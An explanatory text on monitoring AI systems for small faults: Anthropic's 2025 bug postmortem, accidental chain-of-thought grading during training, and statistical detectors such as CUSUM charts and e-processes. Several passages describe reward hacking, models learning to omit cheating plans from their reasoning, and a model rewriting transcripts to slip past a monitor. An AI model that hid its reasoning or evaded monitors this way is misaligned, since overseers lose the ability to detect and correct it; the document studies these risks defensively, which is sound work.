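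### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

The right kind of check sometimes misses a fault because the fault affects too few cases. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour of August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

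By then there were two more bugs:

| Fault | Began | Models | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
| High probabilities for absurd tokens | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Compiler bug in choosing tokens | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) |

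The second bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third bug's history went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates and added a workaround. The cause was a precision mismatch like those in the previous section. Some operations ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable.

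In August 2025 the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. They didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the method, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

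#### Why diagnosis took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

Before a release, the company normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and deployed changes to a small group first. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A score that varies by a point or two between identical runs can't reveal a fault that lowers it by a tenth of a point.

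The evaluations also missed the degradation because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a model writes a wrong token in a program and corrects it a few lines later, a test that runs only the finished program still passes. The user still sees the mistake and waits for the correction.

The bugs overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the complaints hard to interpret. Undoing one change would have left the other faults in place, so continued complaints wouldn't have proved that the change was harmless. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change, which looked routine.

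Users also had contradictory experiences. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to reach it again with follow-up questions, while other users saw nothing unusual. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low misrouting rate can affect many users. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30).

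Privacy rules slowed the work further. Engineers had limited access to users' conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. Users want this protection, and the company said it would build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening the protection.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also replaced the approximate token search with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

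The most important change for the routing error was probably Anthropic's commitment to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A test that sends its questions straight to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing fault, no matter how many questions it contains. Anthropic didn't say how small a fault its new evaluations can detect, so outsiders can't judge whether those evaluations would have caught the original 0.8%.

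### Graders that read the chain of thought

Some faults damage a measurement that developers will need later, such as a model's chain of thought, which can show that the model plans to cheat even when its final answer looks fine. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used the language model GPT-4o to check a coding agent in training for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the agent's chains of thought than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

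Monitoring a model's chains of thought works only if training doesn't reward the model for writing innocent-looking thoughts. Suppose a model writes that it will copy the expected answer into the program instead of solving the problem, and then does so. A grader that sees only the program might give it full marks. A grader that also sees the plan might lower the score, and training then makes that combination of plan and program less likely. But the model can regain the reward by leaving out the plan and cheating as before. The monitor would then report less cheating, just as it would if the model had become honest.

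#### Exposure at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed in its risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error occurred only in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

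The company checked its training for bad tasks and bad behaviour. Before training, it looked for tasks with rewards that a model could exploit or that didn't match the instructions, and it fixed many problems. During training, it monitored the episodes. In a test on realistic reward hacks, a key part of this monitoring flagged about 90% of them often enough for the company to treat them as severe. In a harder test, Mythos Preview could rewrite the transcripts up to 50 times while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the hacks then fell below that threshold. But such checks can work well and still miss this error, which concerned the text that the program passed to the reward code.

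How much harm the exposure did depends on what the reward code did with the text. If the code only compares the total in a spreadsheet with the correct number, a visible chain of thought makes no difference. But in some cases the chains of thought also reached preference models, which are trained to judge the quality of answers and could react to anything in the text. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

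In one partly reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's thinking with a paraphrase, and it solved maths problems just as well. This suggests that on those problems the exact wording held no hidden information that the model needed. But the test can't show whether the model has learned to leave parts of its reasoning out.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research organization Redwood Research points out that an earlier error had already exposed chains of thought in the training of Opus 4.6. That error affected far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier error.

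It also suggests that an audit of 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error, if the auditor knew what to look for. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 1 episode in 10,000 is affected, the same audit has a 1% chance of finding one.

Redwood also proposes changing the chain of thought in a stored episode, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the score changes. Developers could run this test on every type of task, including rare ones. By Bajaj's definition, then, the blindness was incidental here too.

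#### OpenAI's scan of past runs

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought, scanned its earlier runs with it, and found similar faults in several released models. In principle, such a scan only needs to check whether the chain of thought from each episode appears in the grader's stored input, where the grader could read it. The scan therefore depends on complete records of those inputs.

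Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence about the damage. For one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training episodes. OpenAI investigated in several ways:

- It compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different instructions.
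- It measured how well a monitor could detect various behaviours from the models' chains of thought. This monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.
- It retrained another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments in which graders deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one of these had more affected samples than any of the released models, and they didn't substantially change the properties that OpenAI measured.

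The reviewer, who mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions, judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery had caused him about deploying the models. The evidence makes a large, easily measured effect unlikely, but the tests could all have missed a small or narrow one.

The grader comparison, for instance, can miss small effects. Redwood suggests that two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time. If so, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the chain of thought changes 1% of the scores. That could be enough to matter, because a consistent preference pushes the model in the same direction each time, so its effects add up.

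Redwood also considers a narrower case, in which the model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader lowers the score only then. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same. With 1.5% of episodes affected, this would involve 15 episodes in a million. (The review's figure of 150 in a million is a multiplication error.) Redwood puts the chance that the training made the models suppress mentions of harmful goals or similarly worrying things at perhaps 3%.

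Whether so few episodes could have such an effect depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps confidential. Redwood thinks even a tiny fraction of the run could plausibly have involved more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI's own experiments help, but they tested other properties, such as how confident the chain of thought sounds. A model might learn to omit a rare admission much faster or more slowly than it learns to sound confident.

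Redwood's review depends partly on trust in OpenAI. OpenAI shared a draft of the post with Redwood and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but some of its claims rely on evidence it did not share. Redwood writes that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting.

Redwood also warns against focusing only on accidental grading. Models may learn to write uninformative chains of thought because they train on earlier models' outputs, or because training on final answers also changes the reasoning before them. Either could matter more than the small share of accidentally graded episodes. More broadly, Redwood criticizes the companies for procedures that let such errors affect several frontier models before anyone noticed. It thinks the affected models pose little direct danger, but expects similar mistakes to be much more dangerous with more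 capable models.

### How many test items a small fall requires

A well-chosen test can still be too small. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real fault. Suppose a model answered 90% of n questions correctly in January, and its developers now test it on n different questions to see whether its accuracy has fallen.

If the true accuracy is p, the variance of the score on n independent questions is p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the difference between the two scores is the sum of their variances, and its square root is the standard error. An alarm that goes off when the fall exceeds 1.645 standard errors will be false 5% of the time if nothing has changed. For 80% power, the true fall must be another 0.842 standard errors larger, or 2.486 in total. Solving for n gives

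n = 2.486² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. For a fall from 90% to 89%, n is 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.0979)/0.0001, or about 11,600 questions in each test.

The table also shows two designs that require less testing and use slightly different formulas. In one, the developers already know that the old accuracy was exactly 90%, so only the new test adds noise. In the other, they use the same questions both times. The last column assumes that 4% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

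| Fall from 90% | Different questions, per test | Old accuracy known exactly | Same questions both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 45,500 | 22,600 | 9,900 |
| 1 point | 11,600 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 3 points | 1,400 | 670 | 270 |

Detecting a fall in score half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Many benchmarks have far too few questions to detect small falls. With 500 different questions each time, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if it is about five points or more. With 1,000, it detects a one-point fall less than one time in five.

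Using the same questions both times helps because differences in difficulty between questions no longer add noise to the comparison. The advantage shrinks if the model's answers vary a lot from run to run. If 10% of the answers change instead of 4%, detecting a one-point fall requires about 6,200 questions.

These numbers are also too low when questions are related. If questions come in groups of five about the same text, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Detecting a one-point fall when each test uses different questions then takes about 20,900 questions per test.

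A developer who runs many tests also needs a stricter alarm threshold. Twenty weekly benchmarks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will produce one false alarm a week on average. If the rate is cut to 0.1% per test, detecting a one-point fall takes about 29,000 questions instead of 11,600. Tests that accumulate evidence over many weeks can use the data more efficiently.

Splitting the results by server can help much more than adding questions. Anthropic's postmortem of its routing fault gives no accuracy figures, but suppose that accuracy on misrouted requests fell from 90% to 80%. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that drop by comparing two separate samples would take about 1.7 million questions in each. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, it would take about 4,650 in each. Comparing the two types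 of server directly would take only about 155 questions on each, provided that the engineers had recorded which server answered each question.

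## Control charts that accumulate small deviations

A daily test too small to reveal a one-point fall in a single day can reveal it within a few weeks if someone combines the results. Control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s, are a simple way to do this. An operator takes the same measurement at regular intervals and compares it with limits chosen in advance.

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs proposed the first control chart in 1924. A Shewhart chart has a centre line at the normal value and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away. Any reading outside the limits raises an alarm. If readings are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of healthy readings fall outside the limits, so a false alarm occurs about once every 370 readings. This interval is the chart's average run length when nothing is wrong. After a fault begins, the average run length measures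 the detection delay, so it should be short.

A Shewhart chart tests each reading separately, so ten readings in a row that are each 1.5 standard deviations too low raise no alarm, even though such a run would almost never happen by chance.

The CUSUM chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the evidence forward. Let z_t be the number of standard deviations by which the reading on day t is worse than the baseline (negative if it is better). The chart starts at S_0 = 0 and updates a sum every day:

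S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold h. Subtracting a small allowance k each day keeps ordinary noise, which averages zero, from building up. The sum never goes below zero, so a long run of good days can't offset the deviations from a later fault. To detect changes in both directions, an operator runs a second sum with the sign of z_t reversed.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, is a running average that gives recent readings more weight:

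E_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1}

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, a reading from a week ago has about half the weight of today's. With λ = 1 the chart is a Shewhart chart. The alarm goes off when E_t is more than L√(λ/(2 − λ)) from zero. The square root is the long-run standard deviation of E_t, and L is the number of standard deviations E_t can move before the alarm goes off. A smaller λ makes the chart more sensitive to small lasting shifts and slower to respond to large ones.

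### A grader checked every day

Imagine that developers draw 500 items at random every day from a large pool with known answers, and count how many the grader scores correctly. It is normally right on 90% of them. The standard deviation of the daily score is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 percentage points. (If they reused the same 500 items, the score would vary less from day to day, and they would have to estimate the standard deviation from past scores.)

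One day the grader's accuracy falls by one standard deviation, to about 88.7%, and stays there. The first nine scores might look like this, with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Day | Score | Standard deviations below 90% | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.4% | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 90.4% | −0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 87.4% | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 88.8% | 0.89 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 89.6% | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| 6 | 86.8% | 2.39 | 3.52 |
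| 7 | 88.6% | 1.04 | 4.06 |
| 8 | 89.0% | 0.75 | 4.30 |
| 9 | 87.8% | 1.64 | 5.44 |

The CUSUM alarm goes off on day 9. A Shewhart chart gives no alarm, because no score is below its lower limit of 86.0%. The last day on which the CUSUM was zero is also a rough estimate of when the fault began. In this case that estimate is two days late.

After the fall, the Shewhart limit is two standard deviations below the new average. A normal variable goes below that limit 2.28% of the time, so the average delay is 1/0.0228, or 44 days. The delay varies widely, and in one case out of ten it is longer than 100 days. For CUSUM, the average delay is 10.4 days, according to a standard table of run lengths published by the software company SAS.

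CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms here. If the developers watch only for falls, the Shewhart chart raises one every 741 days on average and CUSUM raises one every 931. If they watch for both rises and falls, the averages are 370 and 465 days. The two-sided CUSUM figures in JMP, another statistics package, match the SAS table.

The next table compares charts that detect only decreases. The Shewhart column is calculated from the normal distribution, and the CUSUM columns come from SAS.

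| Lasting fall | Shewhart, 3 standard deviations | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 741 days | 931 days | 737 days |
| 0.25 SD (0.3 points) | 336 | 142 | 84 |
| 0.5 SD (0.7 points) | 161 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 SD (1.3 points) | 44 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 2 SD (2.7 points) | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 SD (4.0 points) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The Shewhart chart is faster only at detecting falls of about three standard deviations or more. Operators who want to detect both large and small falls quickly can run the two charts together, though this produces somewhat more false alarms.

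An EWMA chart performs about as well as CUSUM in this example. With λ = 0.1 and L = 2.8, the limit is 0.64. After a fall of one standard deviation, the expected value of the average after t days is 1 − 0.9ᵗ, which passes 0.64 on day 10. False alarms are about as frequent as with the two-sided CUSUM. However, if the average is on the good side of zero when a fault begins, it must move further to reach the limit, whereas the CUSUM never starts below zero. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* has tables for choosing λ and L. The tables assume independent and typically normal data.

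### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides established

Page introduced both the CUSUM and the two measures the field uses to evaluate control charts. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes these measures as the average time to a false alarm and the average time to detection when the fault is present from the start. In every chart, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

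In its general form, CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios. Each reading contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability density under the fault to its density without the fault. If readings are normally distributed and the fault shifts their mean by δ standard deviations, that logarithm is δ(z − δ/2). Dividing by δ gives the simple chart above with an allowance of k = δ/2, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

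In 1971 the American statistician Gary Lorden asked which method has the shortest delay in the worst case, whenever the change comes and whatever the readings before it. He compared all methods whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ. As γ grows, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

ln γ / I

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio per reading after the change. Lorden proved that CUSUM achieves this limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ, not just for very large ones.

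For normal readings I is δ²/2, so the delay is roughly 2 ln γ/δ². Halving the shift therefore makes the delay about four times as long, but doubling the time between false alarms adds only about 1.4 days when δ is 1. The SAS table agrees. Raising h from 5 to 6 lengthens the time between false alarms from 931 to 2,553 days and adds two days to the delay. (For the delay itself the formula is less accurate at this scale: it gives 13.7 days instead of 10.4.)

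*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, calls Lorden's measure of delay pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible readings before the change. CUSUM's worst case is a sum of zero when the fault begins, which the run-length tables also assume. If the sum is already above zero, the alarm usually comes sooner. The survey adds that CUSUM remains close to optimal for large γ under Moshe Pollak's milder measure.

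Most monitoring data can't meet the theorems' conditions, which are independent readings, a sudden change, and known distributions before and after it. Lorden also treated shifts of unknown size, with a chart that takes the largest sum over a range of possible sizes. But assuming the wrong distribution can delay detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested a CUSUM on 33 measurements taken while a language model was writing, to detect when it began to make things up. The chart assumed that the measurements were normally distributed and unrelated, and its delay of 41 tokens was far above the theoretical minimum.

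### Fixed and rolling baselines

All the delays above assume a fixed baseline. Many monitoring systems use a rolling baseline instead, often for good reasons. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 language model services over more than four months. The researchers had no list of true changes, and some services varied much more than others, so they reported a change only when a test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 samples. That rule suits sudden changes to a model, but not slow ones.

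A rolling baseline can hide a large drop in the grader's accuracy. If accuracy falls by 0.02 standard deviations a day, it falls by 7.3 standard deviations in a year, from 90% to about 80%.

A baseline from the previous 30 days is on average 15.5 days old, so it differs from today's true accuracy by only 15.5 × 0.02 = 0.31 standard deviations. That is below the allowance of 0.5, so the CUSUM falls by 0.19 on an average day. Chance will still push it over the threshold occasionally, about once every 100 days for a steady shift of 0.31 with independent readings. But the alarms don't become more frequent as the damage grows, and anyone who investigates by comparing today with last month finds a difference of less than half a point.

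For a slow ramp, the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of chart. With a baseline fixed from the first day, the average daily contribution to the running sum turns positive after day 25, and the alarm typically comes in the sixth or seventh week. By then accuracy has fallen by about one standard deviation. Even a Shewhart chart has a 50% chance of raising an alarm by about day 60 if its baseline is fixed.

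More generally, the gap between a ramp and a baseline made from the previous w days stays below the allowance k as long as the daily change is less than 2k/(w + 1). For w = 30 and k = 0.5, the limit is 0.032 standard deviations a day, or nearly 16 points a year. A longer window makes a ramp easier to detect. With 180 days, the same ramp of 0.02 standard deviations a day produces a gap of 1.8 standard deviations.

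One compromise is to stop updating the baseline when something seems wrong. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) studies this for a prediction program that compares a fast average of its errors with a slow one, which serves as the baseline. During a long drift, both averages settle at the same level, so their difference disappears. The paper proposes updating the slow average only while the fast one stays within a small margin of it. This works if the drift is fast enough to open a gap wider than the margin, but during a slower drift the baseline keeps updating and follows the errors.

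It is safer to run two charts, one with a rolling baseline to detect sudden faults and one with a fixed baseline to measure the total change. If a legitimate change, such as a new mix of tasks, requires a new baseline, the developers can record how far the baseline shifted and keep a separate limit on the sum of all such shifts.

### Small shifts, correlated scores and parallel charts

CUSUM is designed to respond slowly to shifts smaller than the allowance. In the grader example, a lasting fall of a third of a point takes an average of 142 days to detect. That delay may be fine for a dashboard, but not for a grader used in training, where small biases add up.

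Developers can lower the allowance, as in the last column of the earlier table, to detect a fall of 0.7 points in 29 days instead of 38. Using more data has a larger effect. With 2,000 items a day instead of 500, the standard deviation halves, so the same fall becomes a shift of one standard deviation and the original chart detects it in about 10 days.

Positive correlation between one day's score and the next also causes trouble, because deviations come in runs and the sum can climb without any fault. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each additional day of separation, the variance of a long sum is three times as large as for independent scores. By a rough calculation, false alarms then occur about once a month instead of once every 931 days. *Signed Rank Chart For Tied Observations* (2025) cites work on factory processes that reports both false alarms and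 delayed detection from correlated data.

The usual way to handle correlated scores is to predict each score from the previous ones and chart only the prediction errors, which are close to independent if the prediction model is right. This restores the false alarm rate but weakens the signal. If the correlation between one day's score and the next is 0.5, the predictions adjust to half of a lasting shift from the second day on, and only the other half shows up in the errors. A fall of one standard deviation in the scores then becomes a fall of 0.58 standard deviations in the errors, and the average delay before detection rises from 10 days to about four weeks. Developers can instead chart the original scores and raise the threshold until the chart gives few enough false alarms on old data they trust.

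Running charts in parallel also multiplies false alarms. Twenty independent charts that each raise one every 931 days together raise one every 47 days. Raising h from 5 to 8 on all twenty brings the combined rate back to about one in 950 days. Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the increase is fairly small, from 10 days to 16 for a one-standard-deviation fall.

Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests this for CUSUM or EWMA charts that track a language model judge on anchor items, which are kept the same so that any change in their scores must come from the judge. Standard methods for controlling the rate need a p-value from each chart, the probability of a reading at least as extreme if nothing is wrong. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) cites earlier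 work that calculates p-values for CUSUM.

### A baseline that is wrong from the start

Run-length tables assume that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* acknowledges that this is unlikely in practice. A mean estimated from 30 days of scores has a typical error of 0.18 standard deviations. If the estimate is too high by that amount, the healthy grader seems to have lost accuracy, and false alarms occur about every 230 days instead of every 931. If it is too low, false alarms become rarer and real falls take longer to detect. Using a full year of scores reduces the typical error to 0.05 standard deviations, but it gives a slow fault more time to enter the baseline.

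If the baseline was already corrupt, the centre line has to come from outside evidence, such as answers that experts have checked independently or scores from an archived version of the grader, because more data can't fix the baseline.

After a repair, an operator can restart the sum at half the alarm threshold (h/2) instead of zero, so that the chart raises an alarm sooner if the repair failed. According to SigmaXL, this cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, but it also shortens the average time to a false alarm on a two-sided chart from 465 readings to 430.

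### A trial on language model judges

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the Page–Hinkley chart, a close relative of CUSUM, on language models that judge other models' output. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and in some streams the judge changed after item 300. At every fifth position, the current judge rescored one of 200 anchor items that had fixed human labels. Li used two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries, with 60 streams for each condition.

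Li compared the Page–Hinkley chart with what the paper describes as standard industry practice, a significance test on a rolling window, rerun after every new score. Each test has a 5% false alarm rate, with no correction for repeated testing. The repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams of assistant answers and 67% of those of summaries. The Page–Hinkley chart, with its threshold set on 60 other unchanged streams, raised one in 8% and 3%, respectively.

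However, the chart missed most mild changes. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, average scores moved by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chart detected the change in 8% of the streams of assistant answers and 40% of the streams of summaries.

The chart may have missed changes partly because the streams were short, with only about 180 anchor scores after the change. The threshold also had to cover several charts at once, because the judge scored each assistant answer on five qualities and each could rise or fall. Longer streams would probably have let the chart detect more of the changes, but a team that needs an answer within 180 scores would gain little from it. On the same anchor scores, Li's own method, an e-process, detected the change in 97% and 83% of the streams and needed no separate streams to set its threshold.

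## Tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring

The rolling test in Li's trial raised so many false alarms because a 5% error rate applies to each test, not to the whole series. If a team tests each day's data separately and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm after n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 51% after two weeks and 99% after three months.

Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only today's, makes false alarms accumulate more slowly but doesn't prevent them from accumulating. For an ordinary two-sided 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after 5 looks, 19% after 10 and 37% after 100. It approaches 100% as the number of looks grows, because the sum of many random deviations eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors.

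In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated coin tosses to test a lower bound that should fail 10% of the time. The ordinary bound's failure rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, but quickly exceeded 10% when they rechecked it as the data grew to 1,000 tosses. They also tried dividing the 10% among the checks, giving the i-th check a share proportional to 1/i². This is valid but wasteful, because the hundredth check gets only 0.0006% even though it uses nearly the same data as the ninety-ninth.

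### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

An e-process avoids the problem by measuring evidence as the wealth of someone who bets against the hypothesis. Suppose auditors tolerate a 1% error rate in a store of labels and check random items one at a time. A bettor who suspects the rate is 2% starts with $1. Each wrong label multiplies her wealth by 2, because an error is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%. Each correct label multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.

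If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, she loses money on average.

The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the bettor stops when her wealth reaches $20, or after n items if it hasn't by then. No stopping rule makes a fair bet profitable, so her average final wealth is at most $1. If P is the chance that she reaches $20, those runs contribute at least 20P to the average. The other runs contribute at least zero, because her wealth is never negative. So 20P ≤ 1, and P is at most 5%. This holds for every n, so the auditors can check her wealth after every item for as long as they like.

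*CELEUS* (2026), which applies e-processes to language model evaluations, gives a general definition of an e-process as a quantity that starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis being tested is true. If a monitor raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α.

If the true error rate is 2%, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows on average by

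0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per item. At that rate she reaches $20 after ln 20/0.0039, or about 765 items. The true average is nearer 830, because the last error usually takes her past $20, and single audits vary widely around it. After 800 items with 16 errors, for example, she has about $23, but with 8 errors she has 8 cents.

An ordinary test needs about 790 items for an 80% chance of detecting the same rate, so being able to check the results at any time requires few extra items here. However, the bettor guessed the true rate exactly.

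### Confidence sequences

The auditors may also want to estimate the error rate. For every possible rate m, they can imagine a bettor who bets that the true rate is not m. At any moment, the rates whose bettors have not yet reached $20 form a confidence sequence. A bet against the true rate is fair, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the sequence ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use bets that multiply wealth by

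1 + λ(Z − m)

where Z is the loss on an item, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and λ is a stake that the bettor chooses before seeing the item. The audit is a special case. With Z = 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, m = 0.01 and λ = 1/0.99, the factors are again 2 and 0.98/0.99.

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. Suppose the auditors have found 40 errors in 2,000 items. If each bettor spreads her stake evenly over all possible true rates, the confidence sequence gives an interval of about 1.0% to 3.5% at that point. An ordinary 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 2.6%, but it's valid only if the auditors look once.

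The betting intervals assume a constant error rate, and gradual corruption violates that assumption. For changing rates, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which covers the running error rate (the average of all the rates so far) at every moment.

### Restarting the bet

A bettor who starts long before a fault loses most of her money while she waits. If the error rate is exactly 1% for 10,000 items, her wealth typically shrinks by a factor of about 30 trillion. If the rate then rises to 2%, she needs about 8,700 more items to reach $20, instead of the 765 she would need if she had started with $1 when the rate rose.

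Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by letting a new bettor join with $1 before every item. Whenever the change comes, somebody has just started. If L_n is the factor for item n, the bettors' total wealth is

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1), with M_0 = 0

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts form. The CUSUM form follows only the richest bettor:

M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1)

Taking logarithms turns this into the general CUSUM of the previous section if L_n is a likelihood ratio.

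If the alarm goes off when M_n ≥ c, the average run length is at least c when nothing is wrong. By the time of the alarm, the bettors have put in $1 per item. Their bets are at best fair, so their expected total is at most the expected number of items. The total is at least c when the alarm goes off, so the expected number of items before a false alarm is also at least c.

The proof requires only that each factor average at most 1 given everything before it, so the items don't have to be independent or follow a known distribution. A CUSUM chart tuned to a known shift detects it sooner, because the operator can calculate a lower threshold. The table gives approximate results for the audit, assuming independent items and a healthy rate of exactly 1%.

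| Method | Threshold | Items per false alarm | Items to detect a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned CUSUM | 25 | 10,000 | 640 |
| E-detector, Shiryaev–Roberts form | 10,000 | 13,000 | 900 |
| E-detector, CUSUM form | 10,000 | 4 million | 2,200 |

Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form when nobody can calculate an exact threshold, because it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM form with the same threshold.

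They tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margins in basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and looked for a change from an average of −1 or worse to one above +1. They set the method to run for an average of at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons, before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

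A bound on the average run length is weaker than the guarantee from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With only the weaker bound, a detector that runs long enough will eventually raise one. Shin and colleagues show how to get the stronger guarantee by giving the bettors smaller stakes that add up to at most $1. Later bettors then start with less, so the delay in detecting a change grows with the logarithm of the time before it.

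### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Because much drift is harmless, Podkopaev and Ramdas track a deployed model's error rate instead of its inputs. Before deployment, they use labelled data to calculate an upper bound U on the normal error rate. During deployment they keep updating a lower bound L_t on the running error rate. The alarm goes off when

L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator tolerates. If the two bounds fail with probability at most 5% each, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

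In their main simulation, they tolerated a 5-percentage-point increase in the error rate. With 1,000 labelled items, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, so the lower bound had to rise 7.5 points above that measurement to raise an alarm. A fault that raises the error rate by only one or two points would never trigger an alarm, however long it lasted. The tolerance has to match the harm the operator cares about, and a small tolerance needs a large clean sample.

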